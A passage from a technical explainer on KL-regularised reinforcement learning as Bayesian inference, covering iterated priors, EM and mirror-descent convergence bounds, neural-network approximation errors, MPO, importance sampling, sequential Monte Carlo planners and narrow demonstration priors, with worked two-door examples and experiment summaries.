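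For long episodes, the permitted steps would be too small to be practical, so in practice TRPO limits the average divergence to a fixed value and gives up the strict guarantee. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) derives a lower bound specifically for KL-regularised methods and bases an algorithm on it.

### Conditions for the guarantee

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The new policy's score is at least the prior's return | The return can fall. A policy that always goes left in the chance version has a score of −0.293 and earns 0.4 instead of 0.7. |
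| The soft values average over the true transition probabilities | Conditioning on O favours lucky outcomes. The posterior policy in the chance version earns 0.580 instead of 0.7. |
| The penalty is never negative and is zero for the prior | An entropy bonus can reward pointless choices. With 100 worthless endings behind the left door, the return falls from 0.5 to 0.026. |
| The comparison is with the policy in the penalty | Training can end below its starting point. At β = 10, it can lower the return from 0.94 to 0.790. |
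| Some of the prior's actions lead to different expected returns | The gain is zero at every β, even if a better action exists that the prior never takes. |
| For the ordinary-Q tilt, Q₀ is exact | An error in Q₀ can move probability towards a worse action. |
| The measured score is accurate | A worse policy can pass the test by luck. |
| The reward in the score is the one that matters | The measured return rises, but the outcome that people wanted may get worse. |

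## What happens when each posterior becomes the next prior?

A developer who has computed the regularised optimum q* can make it the new prior and repeat the calculation. If every calculation is exact, the expected return never falls from one round to the next. It approaches the highest return achievable with the actions that the original prior allows, whatever the value of β. In a random environment, these guarantees hold only if each round computes q* rather than the posterior policy.

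### Expectation-maximisation with two policies

This loop is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), in which the quantity to infer is the trajectory behind the event O and the model to refit is the prior policy. Radford Neal and Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1998 that both halves of EM raise the same function. *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* cites their paper for the loop over policies, where the function is the regularised score with the prior as a second variable:

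G(q, π) = J(q) − β · D(q ‖ π).

D(q ‖ π) is short for the expected sum, along q's own trajectories, of the KL divergence from q to π at each state.

The E-step holds the prior π fixed and maximises G over q, which gives q*. The M-step holds q fixed and maximises G over π. Since π appears only in the penalty, the M-step minimises D(q ‖ π), and if every policy is available, the minimiser is π = q. One exact round therefore replaces the prior πₙ with its regularised optimum, πₙ₊₁.

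A policy's score against itself is its plain return, so

J(πₙ₊₁) = G(πₙ₊₁, πₙ₊₁) ≥ G(πₙ₊₁, πₙ) ≥ G(πₙ, πₙ) = J(πₙ).

In the choice version at β = 1, the first E-step raises G from 0.7 to 1.513. The M-step then removes the penalty, which raises G to 2.705. In the second round, the E-step raises G to 3.519 and the M-step raises it to 3.916.

A round doesn't have to maximise G fully, because any increase in G keeps the return from falling. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* uses the ordinary-Q tilt as a partial E-step. The M-step then uses supervised learning to train a neural network to make the actions favoured by q more probable. *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control* (Springenberg, Heess and colleagues, 2020) describes a range of E-steps between the partial and the full one. Each assumes that the agent acts optimally under the penalty for the next K steps and then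 returns to the old policy. K = 1 gives the ordinary-Q tilt, and in the two-door example K = 2 is enough to give q*.

| Rounds (choice version, β = 1) | Return with the full E-step | Return with the ordinary-Q tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.705 | 1.862 |
| 2 | 3.916 | 3.576 |
| 3 | 3.996 | 3.976 |

The first ordinary-Q tilt makes the agent more likely to choose the right door. It also improves the choice of ending, which raises the left door's ordinary value from 0.4 to 3.434. In the second round, the agent goes left 86% of the time.

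The change in the policy from round to round shrinks to zero. By the gain formula, each full round raises the return by β times the sum of the two divergences between successive policies. In the choice version, these sums are 2.005, 1.211 and 0.080 in the first three rounds, and they can't total more than 3.3, the difference between the prior's return and the maximum of 4. But a small change between rounds doesn't show that the policy is good. A prior that always opens the right-hand door doesn't change, and it earns only 1.

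### Repeating the update lowers the temperature

When transitions are deterministic, each round multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(R/β) and renormalises. After n rounds the combined factor is exp(nR/β), so n rounds at temperature β give the same policy as one round at β/n. The returns 2.705, 3.916 and 3.996 are also the returns of a single round at temperatures of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If the temperature varies between rounds, the inverse temperatures add. A round at β = 2 followed by a round at β = 1 equals one round at β = 2/3, because 1/2 + 1 = 3/2.

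The same identity holds for q* when transitions are random, although the argument from trajectory weights no longer applies. Suppose that πₙ is the regularised optimum for the original prior at temperature β/n. The earlier formula for the score of any policy π then gives

J(π) − (β/n) · D(π ‖ π₀) = c − (β/n) · D(π ‖ πₙ),

where c doesn't depend on π. Solving for D(π ‖ πₙ) and substituting it into the objective of the next round leaves

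J(π) − β · D(π ‖ πₙ) = (n + 1) · [ J(π) − β/(n + 1) · D(π ‖ π₀) ] − n · c.

The expression in square brackets is the score against the original prior at temperature β/(n + 1). The next round therefore produces the regularised optimum at that temperature, and the same argument applies to each later round. In the chance version at β = 1, the first three rounds give returns of 0.787, 0.861 and 0.915. The second is the return found earlier for one round at β = 0.5.

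A developer who chooses β to keep the policy close to the original prior thus controls only how far it moves in each round. In the choice version, the divergence from the original prior is 1.192 nats after one round and 2.800 after two. With further rounds it approaches ln 20, or 2.996, the divergence of the policy that always takes the 4.

### How close the policy gets after N rounds

Let π_opt be a policy with the highest expected return. After N rounds at temperature β, the policy π_N is the regularised optimum at β/N, so it scores at least as high as π_opt at that temperature. Its return is at least its score, which gives

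**J(π_opt) − J(π_N) ≤ (β/N) · D(π_opt ‖ π₀).**

Rawlik and colleagues obtained this result in 2012 by comparing successive rounds. In the notation used here, the score formula implies that

J(π_opt) − J(πₙ₊₁) = β · [ D(π_opt ‖ πₙ) − D(π_opt ‖ πₙ₊₁) − D(πₙ₊₁ ‖ πₙ) ].

The last divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. Summing over N rounds then cancels all the intermediate divergences, and the N shortfalls add up to at most β · D(π_opt ‖ π₀). Since the return never falls, the last shortfall is the smallest of them and can't exceed their average, which gives the bound. (The average cost printed in the paper divides N + 1 terms by N, a slip that doesn't affect the limit.)

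This derivation also shows that every round brings the policy closer to π_opt. In the choice version at β = 1, D(π_opt ‖ πₙ) falls from 2.996 to 0.508, then to 0.027 and 0.001.

| Rounds N (choice version, β = 1) | Actual shortfall | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.295 | 2.996 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 1.498 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.999 |

The 1/N bound is loose here because the best return is much higher than the second best, and the bound also covers problems in which the difference between them, Δ, is tiny. With deterministic transitions and finitely many trajectories, each round multiplies the odds of the second-best return against the best by exp(−Δ/β). For the doors Δ is 3, so the shortfall eventually falls about twentyfold each round.

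Rare behaviour slows the exact loop only modestly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that behaviour's probability. Suppose one trajectory in a million has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the rewarded trajectory has a probability of 2.2% after one round and 99.8% after two.

However, behaviour with zero prior probability keeps zero probability in every round. Rawlik and colleagues therefore assume that the prior gives every action positive probability in every state. In a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, the prior only needs to give positive probability to the actions that one optimal policy takes, since D(π_opt ‖ π₀) is then finite.

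### Why the literature often promises only a local optimum

*Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* says the loop recovers a "(locally) optimal policy". The bound gives the global optimum if each round computes q* exactly over all policies and the prior covers an optimal policy.

*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) gives a geometric reason for this. The return can be a complicated function of the policy's action probabilities, because an early choice affects how often a later one matters. For the two doors, it includes the probability of going left times the probability of then picking the 4. But the return is a linear function of how often each state and action occur together. The achievable frequencies form a convex set (any mixture of two members is also a member), and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum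 worse than the global one. The paper proves that the KL penalty is convex in these frequencies, so adding it doesn't create such a maximum.

Restricting the class of policies can remove this convexity. Suppose a badly designed policy has one parameter, x, which is both its probability of going left and its probability of picking the 4 once there. In the choice version its return is 4x² + 1 − x, which falls as x rises from 0 to 1/8, then climbs to 4 at x = 1. Starting from x = 0.05, where the return is 0.96, the policy in this class that maximises the regularised objective at β = 1 has x ≈ 0.023 and a return of 0.979. Further rounds take x towards 0 and the return towards 1. No round lowers the return, but the loop never reaches the policy at x = 1, which is in the class and has a return of 4.

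Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, had already shown that restricted rounds cannot raise the expected cost if each round's set of policies includes the current one. Costs there cannot be negative, so they must settle at some value, but this argument doesn't identify the value. Convergence of the unrestricted loop to an optimal policy was still a conjecture in that paper, and the 2012 paper proved it. (Neural networks add the further problem of an M-step that cannot copy q* exactly.)

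### Repeating exact conditioning in a random environment

In standard EM, q can be a distribution that no policy can produce. The E-step computes the trajectory posterior, including the altered transition probabilities, and the M-step copies the posterior's action probabilities, so in a random environment one round produces the posterior policy rather than q*. Rawlik and colleagues note that their loop departs from standard EM by restricting the E-step to distributions that a policy can produce.

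In the chance version at β = 1, the average of exp(R) is 6.360 behind the left door and 2.718 behind the right. Each round of exact conditioning multiplies the odds of going left by their ratio, 2.34. Moving to the regularised optimum each round instead multiplies the odds by e^−0.6, or 0.549, because the left door's average reward is 0.6 lower.

| Rounds (chance version, β = 1) | q*: probability of left | q*: return | Posterior policy: probability of left | Posterior policy: return |
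|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.787 | 0.701 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.861 | 0.846 | 0.493 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.915 | 0.928 | 0.443 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Exact conditioning ends with a policy that always goes left, for a return of 0.4, the worst available. This contradicts the convergence claim for the posterior policy in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement*, because always going left isn't even a local optimum, as any shift towards the right door would raise the return.

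Each round still raises the probability of O. The average of exp(R) is 5.269 after the first round, 5.797 after the second and 6.096 after the third, and it approaches 6.360. Conditioning on the faithful label, drawn with probability R/4, instead multiplies the odds of going left by 0.4 each round. The return is then 0.829 after one round and 0.917 after two, and approaches 1.

Rawlik and colleagues prove that repeated exact conditioning converges to the policy that maximises β · log E[exp(R/β)], which is exponential utility with λ = 1/β. This objective becomes less risk-seeking as β grows, so they suggest that repeated inference can produce nearly optimal policies when β is large. In the doors example, the policy converges to the right door for any β above about 1.97. At β = 2 the odds change by 0.6% per round, and it takes about 770 rounds to bring the probability of going left below 1%.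 At β = 10 it takes 89 rounds.

The temperature identity doesn't hold for the posterior policy in the chance version. Ten rounds at β = 10 give a return of 0.776, while one round at β = 1 gives 0.580. Each new round starts from the environment's real odds for the ending, so the distortion of those odds doesn't compound as it would within a single round at low temperature.

### Fixed and moving priors

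Repeating an algorithm's steps doesn't remove the penalty if the prior stays the same. Serra-Gomez and colleagues prove, for finite action sets, that alternately evaluating and improving a policy against one fixed prior converges to the regularised optimum. In the choice version at β = 1, such an algorithm converges to 2.705. Springenberg and colleagues likewise distinguish algorithms that optimise only q, which trade reward against closeness to the prior, from those that alternate between q and π, which can reach the highest expected reward.

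*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) bounds how much return a fixed penalty can lose. If the penalty at each state lies between L and U, the optimal penalised policy's return is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy. With a uniform prior over n actions, U − L is β · ln n. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the bound is about 6.9. As a remedy, the paper penalises divergence from the previous policy instead.

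Neu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, the largest farthest from the start. The agent had to learn the transition probabilities while it searched, and its moves failed 10% of the time. They ran each setting 20 times, with 500 iterations of 500 samples per run. Every method performed poorly with a strong penalty and settled early on the reward of 50 with a very weak one. At intermediate strengths, the methods with a moving prior or a gradually weakening penalty sometimes found the best path, but the method with a fixed uniform prior and a fixed penalty never did. The experiment tests exploration as well as the penalty, so it doesn't measure either effect separately.

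Moving the prior also creates problems. An algorithm has to re-estimate the soft Q-function after each M-step, because that function depends on the prior. The policy also becomes less and less random, which is a problem if the agent still needs to explore. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* analyses this loss of randomness for a controller that adds random disturbances to its inputs to learn how a machine responds. If the current policy becomes the next prior and the penalty weight stays constant, the variance of these disturbances is roughly proportional to 1/n after n rounds.

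The paper solves this by tempering the prior. Before each round, the method raises the current policy's probabilities to a power α below 1 and renormalises, which makes the policy more random. On a known system, the variance then stays above a fixed level, while the average action still approaches the optimal one. Tempering amounts to adding an entropy bonus with weight (1 − α)β. In the chance version with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the policy keeps trying both doors, settling at going left 23% of the time, and its return settles at 0.861 and never reaches 1.

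In other applications, staying close to the original prior is part of the goal, so a fixed prior is the natural choice. Training methods for language models sometimes combine fixed and updated priors by resetting the reference policy at intervals.

### Mirror descent and estimation errors

Optimisation researchers know this loop as mirror descent. Each step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a divergence from the current point. Here the approximation is exact because the return is linear in the state-action frequencies. Neu and colleagues show that the finite-episode method of Rawlik and colleagues is an exact instance of mirror descent.

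Neu and colleagues also show that an idealised form of TRPO is approximate mirror descent, because it relies on the first-order estimate of the gain. Each update tilts the latest policy by the ordinary Q-function. They identify this update with an older algorithm that has a convergence proof, so idealised TRPO converges to an optimal policy. The original TRPO analysis guaranteed only that the return never falls, which did not rule out stalling below the optimum.

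Convergence can be faster when a fixed regulariser remains in the objective. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves linear convergence for discounted problems of this kind, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Similarly, in *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, the cost bound for a known system shrinks by a constant factor per round with tempering, but only like a power of 1/n without it.

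Real algorithms work with estimated Q-values, and the moving prior changes how errors in these estimates affect the policy. Repeating the ordinary-Q tilt n times gives

πₙ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp( (Q₀(s, a) + Q₁(s, a) + … + Qₙ₋₁(s, a)) / β ),

where Qₖ is the Q-function estimated in round k. The sum is n times the average estimate, so independent errors partly cancel. For example, suppose that in the chance version each round estimates the difference between the doors, which is really 0.6, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. An agent that trusts only its latest estimate prefers the wrong door 27% of the time. After 25 rounds, the averaged estimates favour the wrong door with a probability of only about 0.1%.

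*Leverage the Average* proves a general version of this result for approximate value iteration with a KL penalty. Its performance bound depends on an average of the estimation errors, whereas the errors accumulate in earlier bounds. The bound also grows linearly with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), instead of quadratically. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, so this factor is 100 rather than 10,000.

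Averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs in every round, such as the risk-seeking error of exact conditioning. If the agent always overvalues the left door by 1, the average estimate favours it by 0.4, and the policy converges to the wrong door.

A learner can also lose an action that the exact loop would recover. In the choice version at β = 0.1, the first ordinary-Q tilt reduces the probability of going left to 0.25%. With exact values, the second round reverses this. But a learner that estimates values from 100 fresh episodes has a 78% chance of never going left, in which case it gets no data showing that the action's value has changed.

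## Does the guarantee survive approximation by a neural network?

The guarantee holds if training maximises the regularised score and the network can represent the prior, because the new policy then satisfies F(new) ≥ J(old). Many algorithms instead estimate the posterior and train a network to imitate it, and an imperfect imitation can get less reward than the prior. Estimated values and small samples add more error. No theorem covers a complete algorithm with all of these errors, so the evidence for such algorithms is experimental.

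### A policy that cannot match the posterior

A network has limited capacity, so it may respond the same way to situations that require different actions. Suppose an agent faces two equally likely contexts, and its policy has a single parameter p, the probability of taking action 1 in either context. Action 1 gives a reward of 3 in context A and −2 in context B, and action 2 always gives 0, so the expected return is p/2. The prior has p = 0.9 and an expected return of 0.450.

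At β = 1, the posterior takes action 1 with probability 0.994 in context A and 0.549 in context B, but the policy must use the same probability p in both. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a network, chooses the p that makes actions drawn from the posterior most probable. That p is the average of the two probabilities, 0.772, and the resulting policy earns less than the prior. Choosing the p with the highest regularised score gives 0.937, and that policy earns more than the prior.

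| Policy | p | Expected return | Score F | KL(posterior ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| Maximum-likelihood fit | 0.772 | 0.386 | 0.316 | 0.176 | 0.381 |
| Highest score | 0.937 | 0.468 | 0.460 | 0.319 | 0.237 |

Both methods minimise a KL divergence between the policy and the posterior, but in opposite directions. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(posterior ‖ policy), the forward KL, which is large when the policy rarely does something that the posterior does often. In context B, the posterior takes action 2 with probability 45% and the prior with probability 10%, so the maximum-likelihood fit lowers p. Maximising the score minimises KL(policy ‖ posterior), the reverse KL, by the identity for the score.

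In this example, the forward KL averages the posterior's probabilities and the reverse KL averages its log-odds. Tilting adds the reward to the log-odds of action 1, so averaging the log-odds adds the average reward, 0.5, and p rises. Probabilities reflect rewards less accurately because they can't exceed 1. A reward of 3 raises the probability only from 0.9 to 0.994, while a reward of −2 lowers it to 0.549.

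The proof that expectation-maximisation never lowers the return assumes that the M-step copies the posterior exactly, so it does not apply when a neural network only approximates the posterior. In the example, the first E-step raises the joint objective G from 0.450 to 0.697, and the M-step raises it to 0.767. But this last value is the posterior's return of 0.943 minus the remaining divergence of 0.176, and the fitted policy's return is only 0.386.

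The next E-step raises G to 0.827, which is the average log evidence with the fitted policy as the prior. Further rounds keep raising the average log evidence, as expectation-maximisation guarantees, but p falls towards 0.552 and the return falls towards 0.276. If each round maximises the score instead, p approaches 1 and the return approaches 0.5, the highest return possible with a shared p.

*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* favours the reverse KL for its improvement guarantees, but also found that the forward KL can make the agent explore more in simple continuous-action tasks, although the resulting policy was further from optimal. Maximum likelihood is also convenient because an algorithm can apply it to weighted samples it has already collected, whereas the reverse KL requires averages over the actions of the current policy, which changes with every update.

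### Errors in the estimated score

An algorithm usually estimates the score with a critic, a network trained to predict values. Suppose that the estimate F̂ is within ε of the true score for every policy in the class, that the class contains the prior, and that π′ has the highest estimated score. Then

**J(π′) ≥ F(π′) ≥ F̂(π′) − ε ≥ F̂(π₀) − ε ≥ J(π₀) − 2ε.**

The possible loss is 2ε because the estimate may be up to ε too high for the new policy and up to ε too low for the prior. If the prior's return is known exactly, the possible loss falls to ε. If training stops at an estimated score δ below the highest, the possible loss grows by δ.

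The return can fall by nearly 2ε. In the chance version of the two doors, if a critic estimates the value of the left door as 0.71 instead of 0.4 and the right door as 0.69 instead of 1, then ε is 0.31. A prior that goes right 99% of the time has an expected return of 0.994. At β = 0.001, the new policy almost always goes left and has an expected return of about 0.4, so the return falls by about 0.594, close to the bound of 0.62.

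A larger β reduces the damage. The first inequality in the proof drops the new policy's penalty, and keeping it gives

J(π′) ≥ J(π₀) − 2ε + β · D(π′ ‖ π₀),

where D is the expected divergence along the new policy's trajectories. The return can therefore fall only if the penalty is below 2ε. At β = 1, the same critic would lower the return in the example by only about 0.0001.

Errors can add up over an episode. Suppose an algorithm tilts the prior by estimates of its ordinary Q-values, each wrong by at most δ. By the argument above, each decision can then lose up to 2δ compared with following the prior, so an episode of T decisions can lose up to 2δT. For δ = 0.01 and 100 decisions, that is a loss of up to 2.

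These bounds hold only if the largest error is limited, and a small average error isn't enough. Training tends to pick policies that the critic overestimates, just as ordinary Q-learning tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. The critic also has the least data about actions that the prior rarely takes.

### Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* introduced MPO, an algorithm that combines a critic with a maximum-likelihood fit. The agent stores its experience and trains the critic to predict the ordinary Q-values of its current policy, correcting for data collected by older policies.

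In the E-step, the algorithm samples several actions from the current policy in each stored state and weights them by exp(Q/η). The temperature η plays the role of β, and the algorithm adjusts it to keep the average KL divergence from the current policy within a limit, which was 0.1 in the control experiments. This trust region is easier to set than a fixed penalty because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

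The M-step fits the policy network to these weighted actions, which minimises the forward KL. A second trust region limits how far the network moves from its previous version. For continuous control, the policy is a normal distribution, and the algorithm sets separate limits of 0.1 for its mean and 0.0001 for its covariance. The average action can then change quickly while the randomness decreases slowly, so the agent continues to explore. The paper reports that the M-step constraint made training much more stable.

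The paper also proves that a simplified version of MPO never lowers the joint objective. The proof assumes exact Q-values, sufficiently small gradient steps and no prior preference among network parameters. The last assumption excludes the M-step's trust region, which the paper derives from a preference for parameters near the current ones.

This theorem does not guarantee that the network's own return rises. The example with a shared p can satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions, yet a small gradient step moves p slightly below 0.9, which raises the joint objective and lowers the return. The trust regions would slow this decline but not reverse it.

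MPO still learned well in experiments. On a simulated obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it needed about 70,000 trajectories to match a policy that took PPO about a million. It also solved a suite of 18 smaller control tasks with one set of hyperparameters. The networks may have been flexible enough that the compromise between states mattered little, but the experiments don't separate this explanation from others.

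### Importance weights and small samples

The posterior usually has too many possible actions or trajectories to enumerate, so algorithms estimate it from samples. They draw trajectories from a distribution they can sample, called the proposal, and correct for the mismatch with importance weights:

w(τ) = P(τ | π₀) · exp(R(τ)/β) / P(τ | proposal).

After normalisation, the weighted samples approximate the posterior. If the proposal is the prior, the weight is exp(R/β). If the proposal is the posterior, every weight equals Z and the samples need no correction.

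Very unequal weights waste most of the samples. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With β = 1 in the choice version of the two doors, 1,000 samples from the prior have an effective size of about 134. If an episode repeated the problem ten times, its weight would be the product of ten such weights, and a billion sampled episodes would have an effective size of about two.

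*FLAG* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) addresses this collapse in control tasks with many joints, where samples from the whole action space rarely land near good actions. The method samples only near each action the policy proposes, which makes the weights more even. On a simulated running dog, it scored 0.621 out of 1 with two samples per update and 0.677 with 32.

The method then fits the policy network to the weighted averages of these samples. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound, reduced by the error of this fit, on how much each update raises their joint objective. They state that the bound relies on idealised assumptions and isn't a guarantee for the neural implementation, so they measured the error on a simulated walker. Averaged over three runs, updates retained 92% of the ideal improvement after 100,000 steps and 64% after a million. These percentages describe the fit to the target distribution,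 not the gain in return.

Using only the ranking of the returns also avoids extreme weights. De Vries and colleagues train language-model agents by repeatedly drawing a small batch of stored trajectories, keeping the best few and training the model to imitate them. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, keeping the best one or two out of five worked about as well as standard methods. When they kept three, the success rate rose to about 40% and then collapsed.

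An attempt at a Sokoban puzzle either succeeds or fails, so a batch with fewer than three successes has to fill the rest of its three selected places with failures. If 40% of the stored attempts succeed, this happens in 68% of batches. On average, 63% of the selected attempts would still be successes, so imitating them should help if there were enough data. de Vries and colleagues attribute the collapse to finite samples. As the success rate falls, more failures enter the training data, which lowers the rate further. Larger batches and more stored attempts reduce the risk but slow learning.

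### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) estimates the posterior by moving many simulated trajectories, called particles, forward in parallel. After each step, it multiplies a particle's weight by

( π₀(a | s) / q(a | s) ) · exp( (r + V(s′) − V(s)) / β ),

where q is now the proposal policy and V is an estimate of the soft value. This is the form for deterministic transitions. Including V lets the algorithm favour a promising particle before any reward arrives. At intervals, the algorithm resamples: it draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, which duplicates heavy particles and discards light ones, and then makes the weights equal again.

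Resampling concentrates computation on good trajectories, but it also removes information about the first action, which is the one a planning agent has to choose. Statisticians call this path degeneracy. With four equally weighted particles and resampling after every step, the chance that two randomly chosen final particles descend from different initial particles is 0.75 to the power of the number of steps, which is 32% after four steps and 1% after 16.

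Earlier SMC planners set the probability of each first action to the share of surviving particles that began with it. *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* tests this estimate in an environment where every reward is zero, so the best regularised policy is uniformly random. As the planner looks further ahead, the estimate instead concentrates on a single action.

The paper's planner, TRT-SMC, keeps a running estimate of the soft Q-value of each first action. At every step, it adds the log of the average weight increase among the particles that still descend from that action. If resampling removes all of them, the action keeps its latest estimate. The planner then tilts the prior by these estimates, so an action without surviving particles can still have positive probability. In the zero-reward test, looking further ahead no longer distorted the policy.

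TRT-SMC also tilts the proposal towards actions with high estimated Q-values. This makes the weights more even, but errors in the critic then bias the search. To limit the bias, the planner restricts the proposal's KL divergence from the prior at each state to a fraction α of the greedy policy's divergence. The main experiments use α = 0.1.

### The TRT-SMC experiments

*Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* tests the planner on two discrete tasks, the game Snake and a Rubik's cube at most seven moves from its solution. It also tests control of two simulated walking bodies, Ant and HalfCheetah. It compares the planner with an earlier SMC planner, a strong version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and several model-free methods, which learn without planning. It repeats each experiment with 30 random seeds.

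With four particles and four steps of lookahead, TRT-SMC learned faster and reached higher returns than the earlier SMC planner on every task. The advantage shrank on the discrete tasks as the planning budget grew. MCTS took much longer to run. On Snake, with a budget of 64 simulated steps, it took about three hours, compared with under 30 minutes for the SMC planners.

The main comparison gives the planners an accurate simulator but counts only steps in the real environment. When the paper also counts the steps inside the planner, the model-free methods are more sample-efficient. The advantage of planning therefore depends on having a simulator whose steps take little compute.

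The paper also tests individual parts of the method. On Ant, it compares two targets for training the critic. The usual target uses the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, while the alternative uses an estimate from the planner's search.

| Value of the next state (Ant) | Average final return |
|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 6911.8 |
| Equal mixture of both | 7214.7 |
| Planner's estimate | 7457.1 |

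The planner's estimate raised the average return by about 8%. This average covers several planner settings, all without the tilted proposal. The confidence intervals for the first and last rows don't overlap, since one ends at 7146.7 and the other begins at 7200.3.

Particles that reach the end of an episode provide no further information, so "revived resampling" returns them to their last non-terminal state. This made no clear difference on Snake, where episodes often end early. The average return was 45.7 with revived resampling and 44.7 without it, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

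Tilting the proposal helped most when there were few particles. A fixed temperature of 0.1 didn't bring the same benefit as the adaptive trust region, and the best α varied between tasks. In a test with four particles and no tilting, increasing the lookahead from 4 to 16 steps lowered the final return when the planner counted surviving particles, but not when it used the running estimates.

These results support the fixes for path degeneracy and using search to train the critic. They compare returns during and after training, so they don't show that each update improved on its prior.

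### When the prior is too narrow

Developers often obtain a prior by training a network to imitate expert demonstrations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that such priors can destabilise later training. For continuous actions, the network usually outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. In states unlike those in the demonstrations, the variance often shrinks almost to zero, although the demonstrations give little basis for such a narrow distribution there.

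The KL divergence between two normal distributions includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²),

where μ and μ₀ are the means of the new policy and the prior, and σ₀² is the prior's variance. If the means differ by 0.3, this term is 4.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 45 nats at 0.001. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training gradient can grow without limit as the prior's variance approaches zero.

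They then tested priors with the same mean actions but different variances. The mean actions achieved 60% of optimal performance. At smaller variances, the penalty and gradients became very large and learning slowed or failed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

With a narrow prior, the exact regularised optimum would still achieve at least as much reward as the prior. But the penalty would keep the optimum close to the prior even where the prior's actions are poor, and large gradients make the optimum hard to reach in training.

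A minimum variance doesn't solve the problem, because the prior also needs to become less certain away from the demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, they compared priors that had the same mean actions and differed only in their variance estimates. The success rate was nearly 100% with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with the neural-network estimates, even though the network priors had a minimum variance of about 0.01.

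The Gaussian process takes more computation as the number of demonstrations grows. With 15,000 data points on HalfCheetah, each round of training took 46.5 seconds instead of 12. However, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15 demonstrations on that task.

### A planner as a changing prior

In the planner-based method of Serra-Gomez and colleagues, the prior changes during training. The planner simulates many action sequences in a learned model of the environment, weights the best ones by exponentiated return, and fits a normal distribution to them. The policy network proposes some of the sequences, so a better policy leads to better plans, which provide a better prior for the policy.

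Running the planner again for every training example would take a lot of computation, so the agent stores its plans. Older plans come from earlier versions of the policy, so plans for the same state can differ. Serra-Gomez and colleagues train a second network to summarise the stored plans, which gives the policy a more consistent prior. In experiments, this network performed as well as the stored plans on average and better on some tasks.

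They compared their method with TD-MPC2, which trains the policy without a penalty for leaving the planner's distribution, and with BMPC, a 2025 method that trains the policy only to copy the planner. The tests covered 21 simulated dog and humanoid tasks, with five runs per task. For each group of tasks, the table gives a summary score that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

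| Method | 7 dog and humanoid tasks | 14 harder humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 886 | 255 |
| BMPC | 936 | 590 |
| Planner as prior, penalty weight 0.1 | 940 | 532 |
| Planner as prior, penalty weight 1 | 939 | 723 |
| Planner as prior, penalty weight 9 | 938 | 744 |

The penalty weight hardly mattered on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, weights of 1 and 9 gave the highest scores, but the confidence intervals are wide (417 to 917 for a weight of 1, and 261 to 868 for BMPC). The difference was clearer on some individual tasks, such as a balancing task where a weight of 9 scored 690, BMPC scored 87 and TD-MPC2 scored 66.

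The direction of the KL divergence matters again when the second network summarises the stored plans. The forward KL produces a broad distribution that covers conflicting plans, while the reverse KL favours one group of similar plans. In the experiments, the forward KL helped at low penalty weights on a stair-climbing task that requires exploration. It did worse on the balancing task, which rewards precise actions.

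## How well does the equivalence describe language-model training?

When a language model writes text without using tools, the best policy under a KL penalty is exactly a Bayesian posterior over responses. Adding a given token to a text has only one possible result, so there are no chance outcomes whose probabilities the posterior could distort. But training only approximates this posterior, and some common ways of implementing the penalty move the policy away from it.

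For a prompt x and a complete response y, the posterior is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. It may be a score from a reward model (a network that predicts human preferences), or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the prior answers correctly with probability p, the posterior does so with probability

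p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β)).

At β = 0.1, a success rate of 1% becomes 99.6%. The probability of every correct response rises by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change.

The soft value of an unfinished text is β times the log of the average of exp(R/β) over the prior's completions. For right-or-wrong rewards, it equals β · log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)), where p is now the prior's chance of finishing the text correctly. At β = 0.1, a text with a 1% chance of success has a soft value of 0.54, although its ordinary value is 0.01.

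### The case for treating fine-tuning as inference

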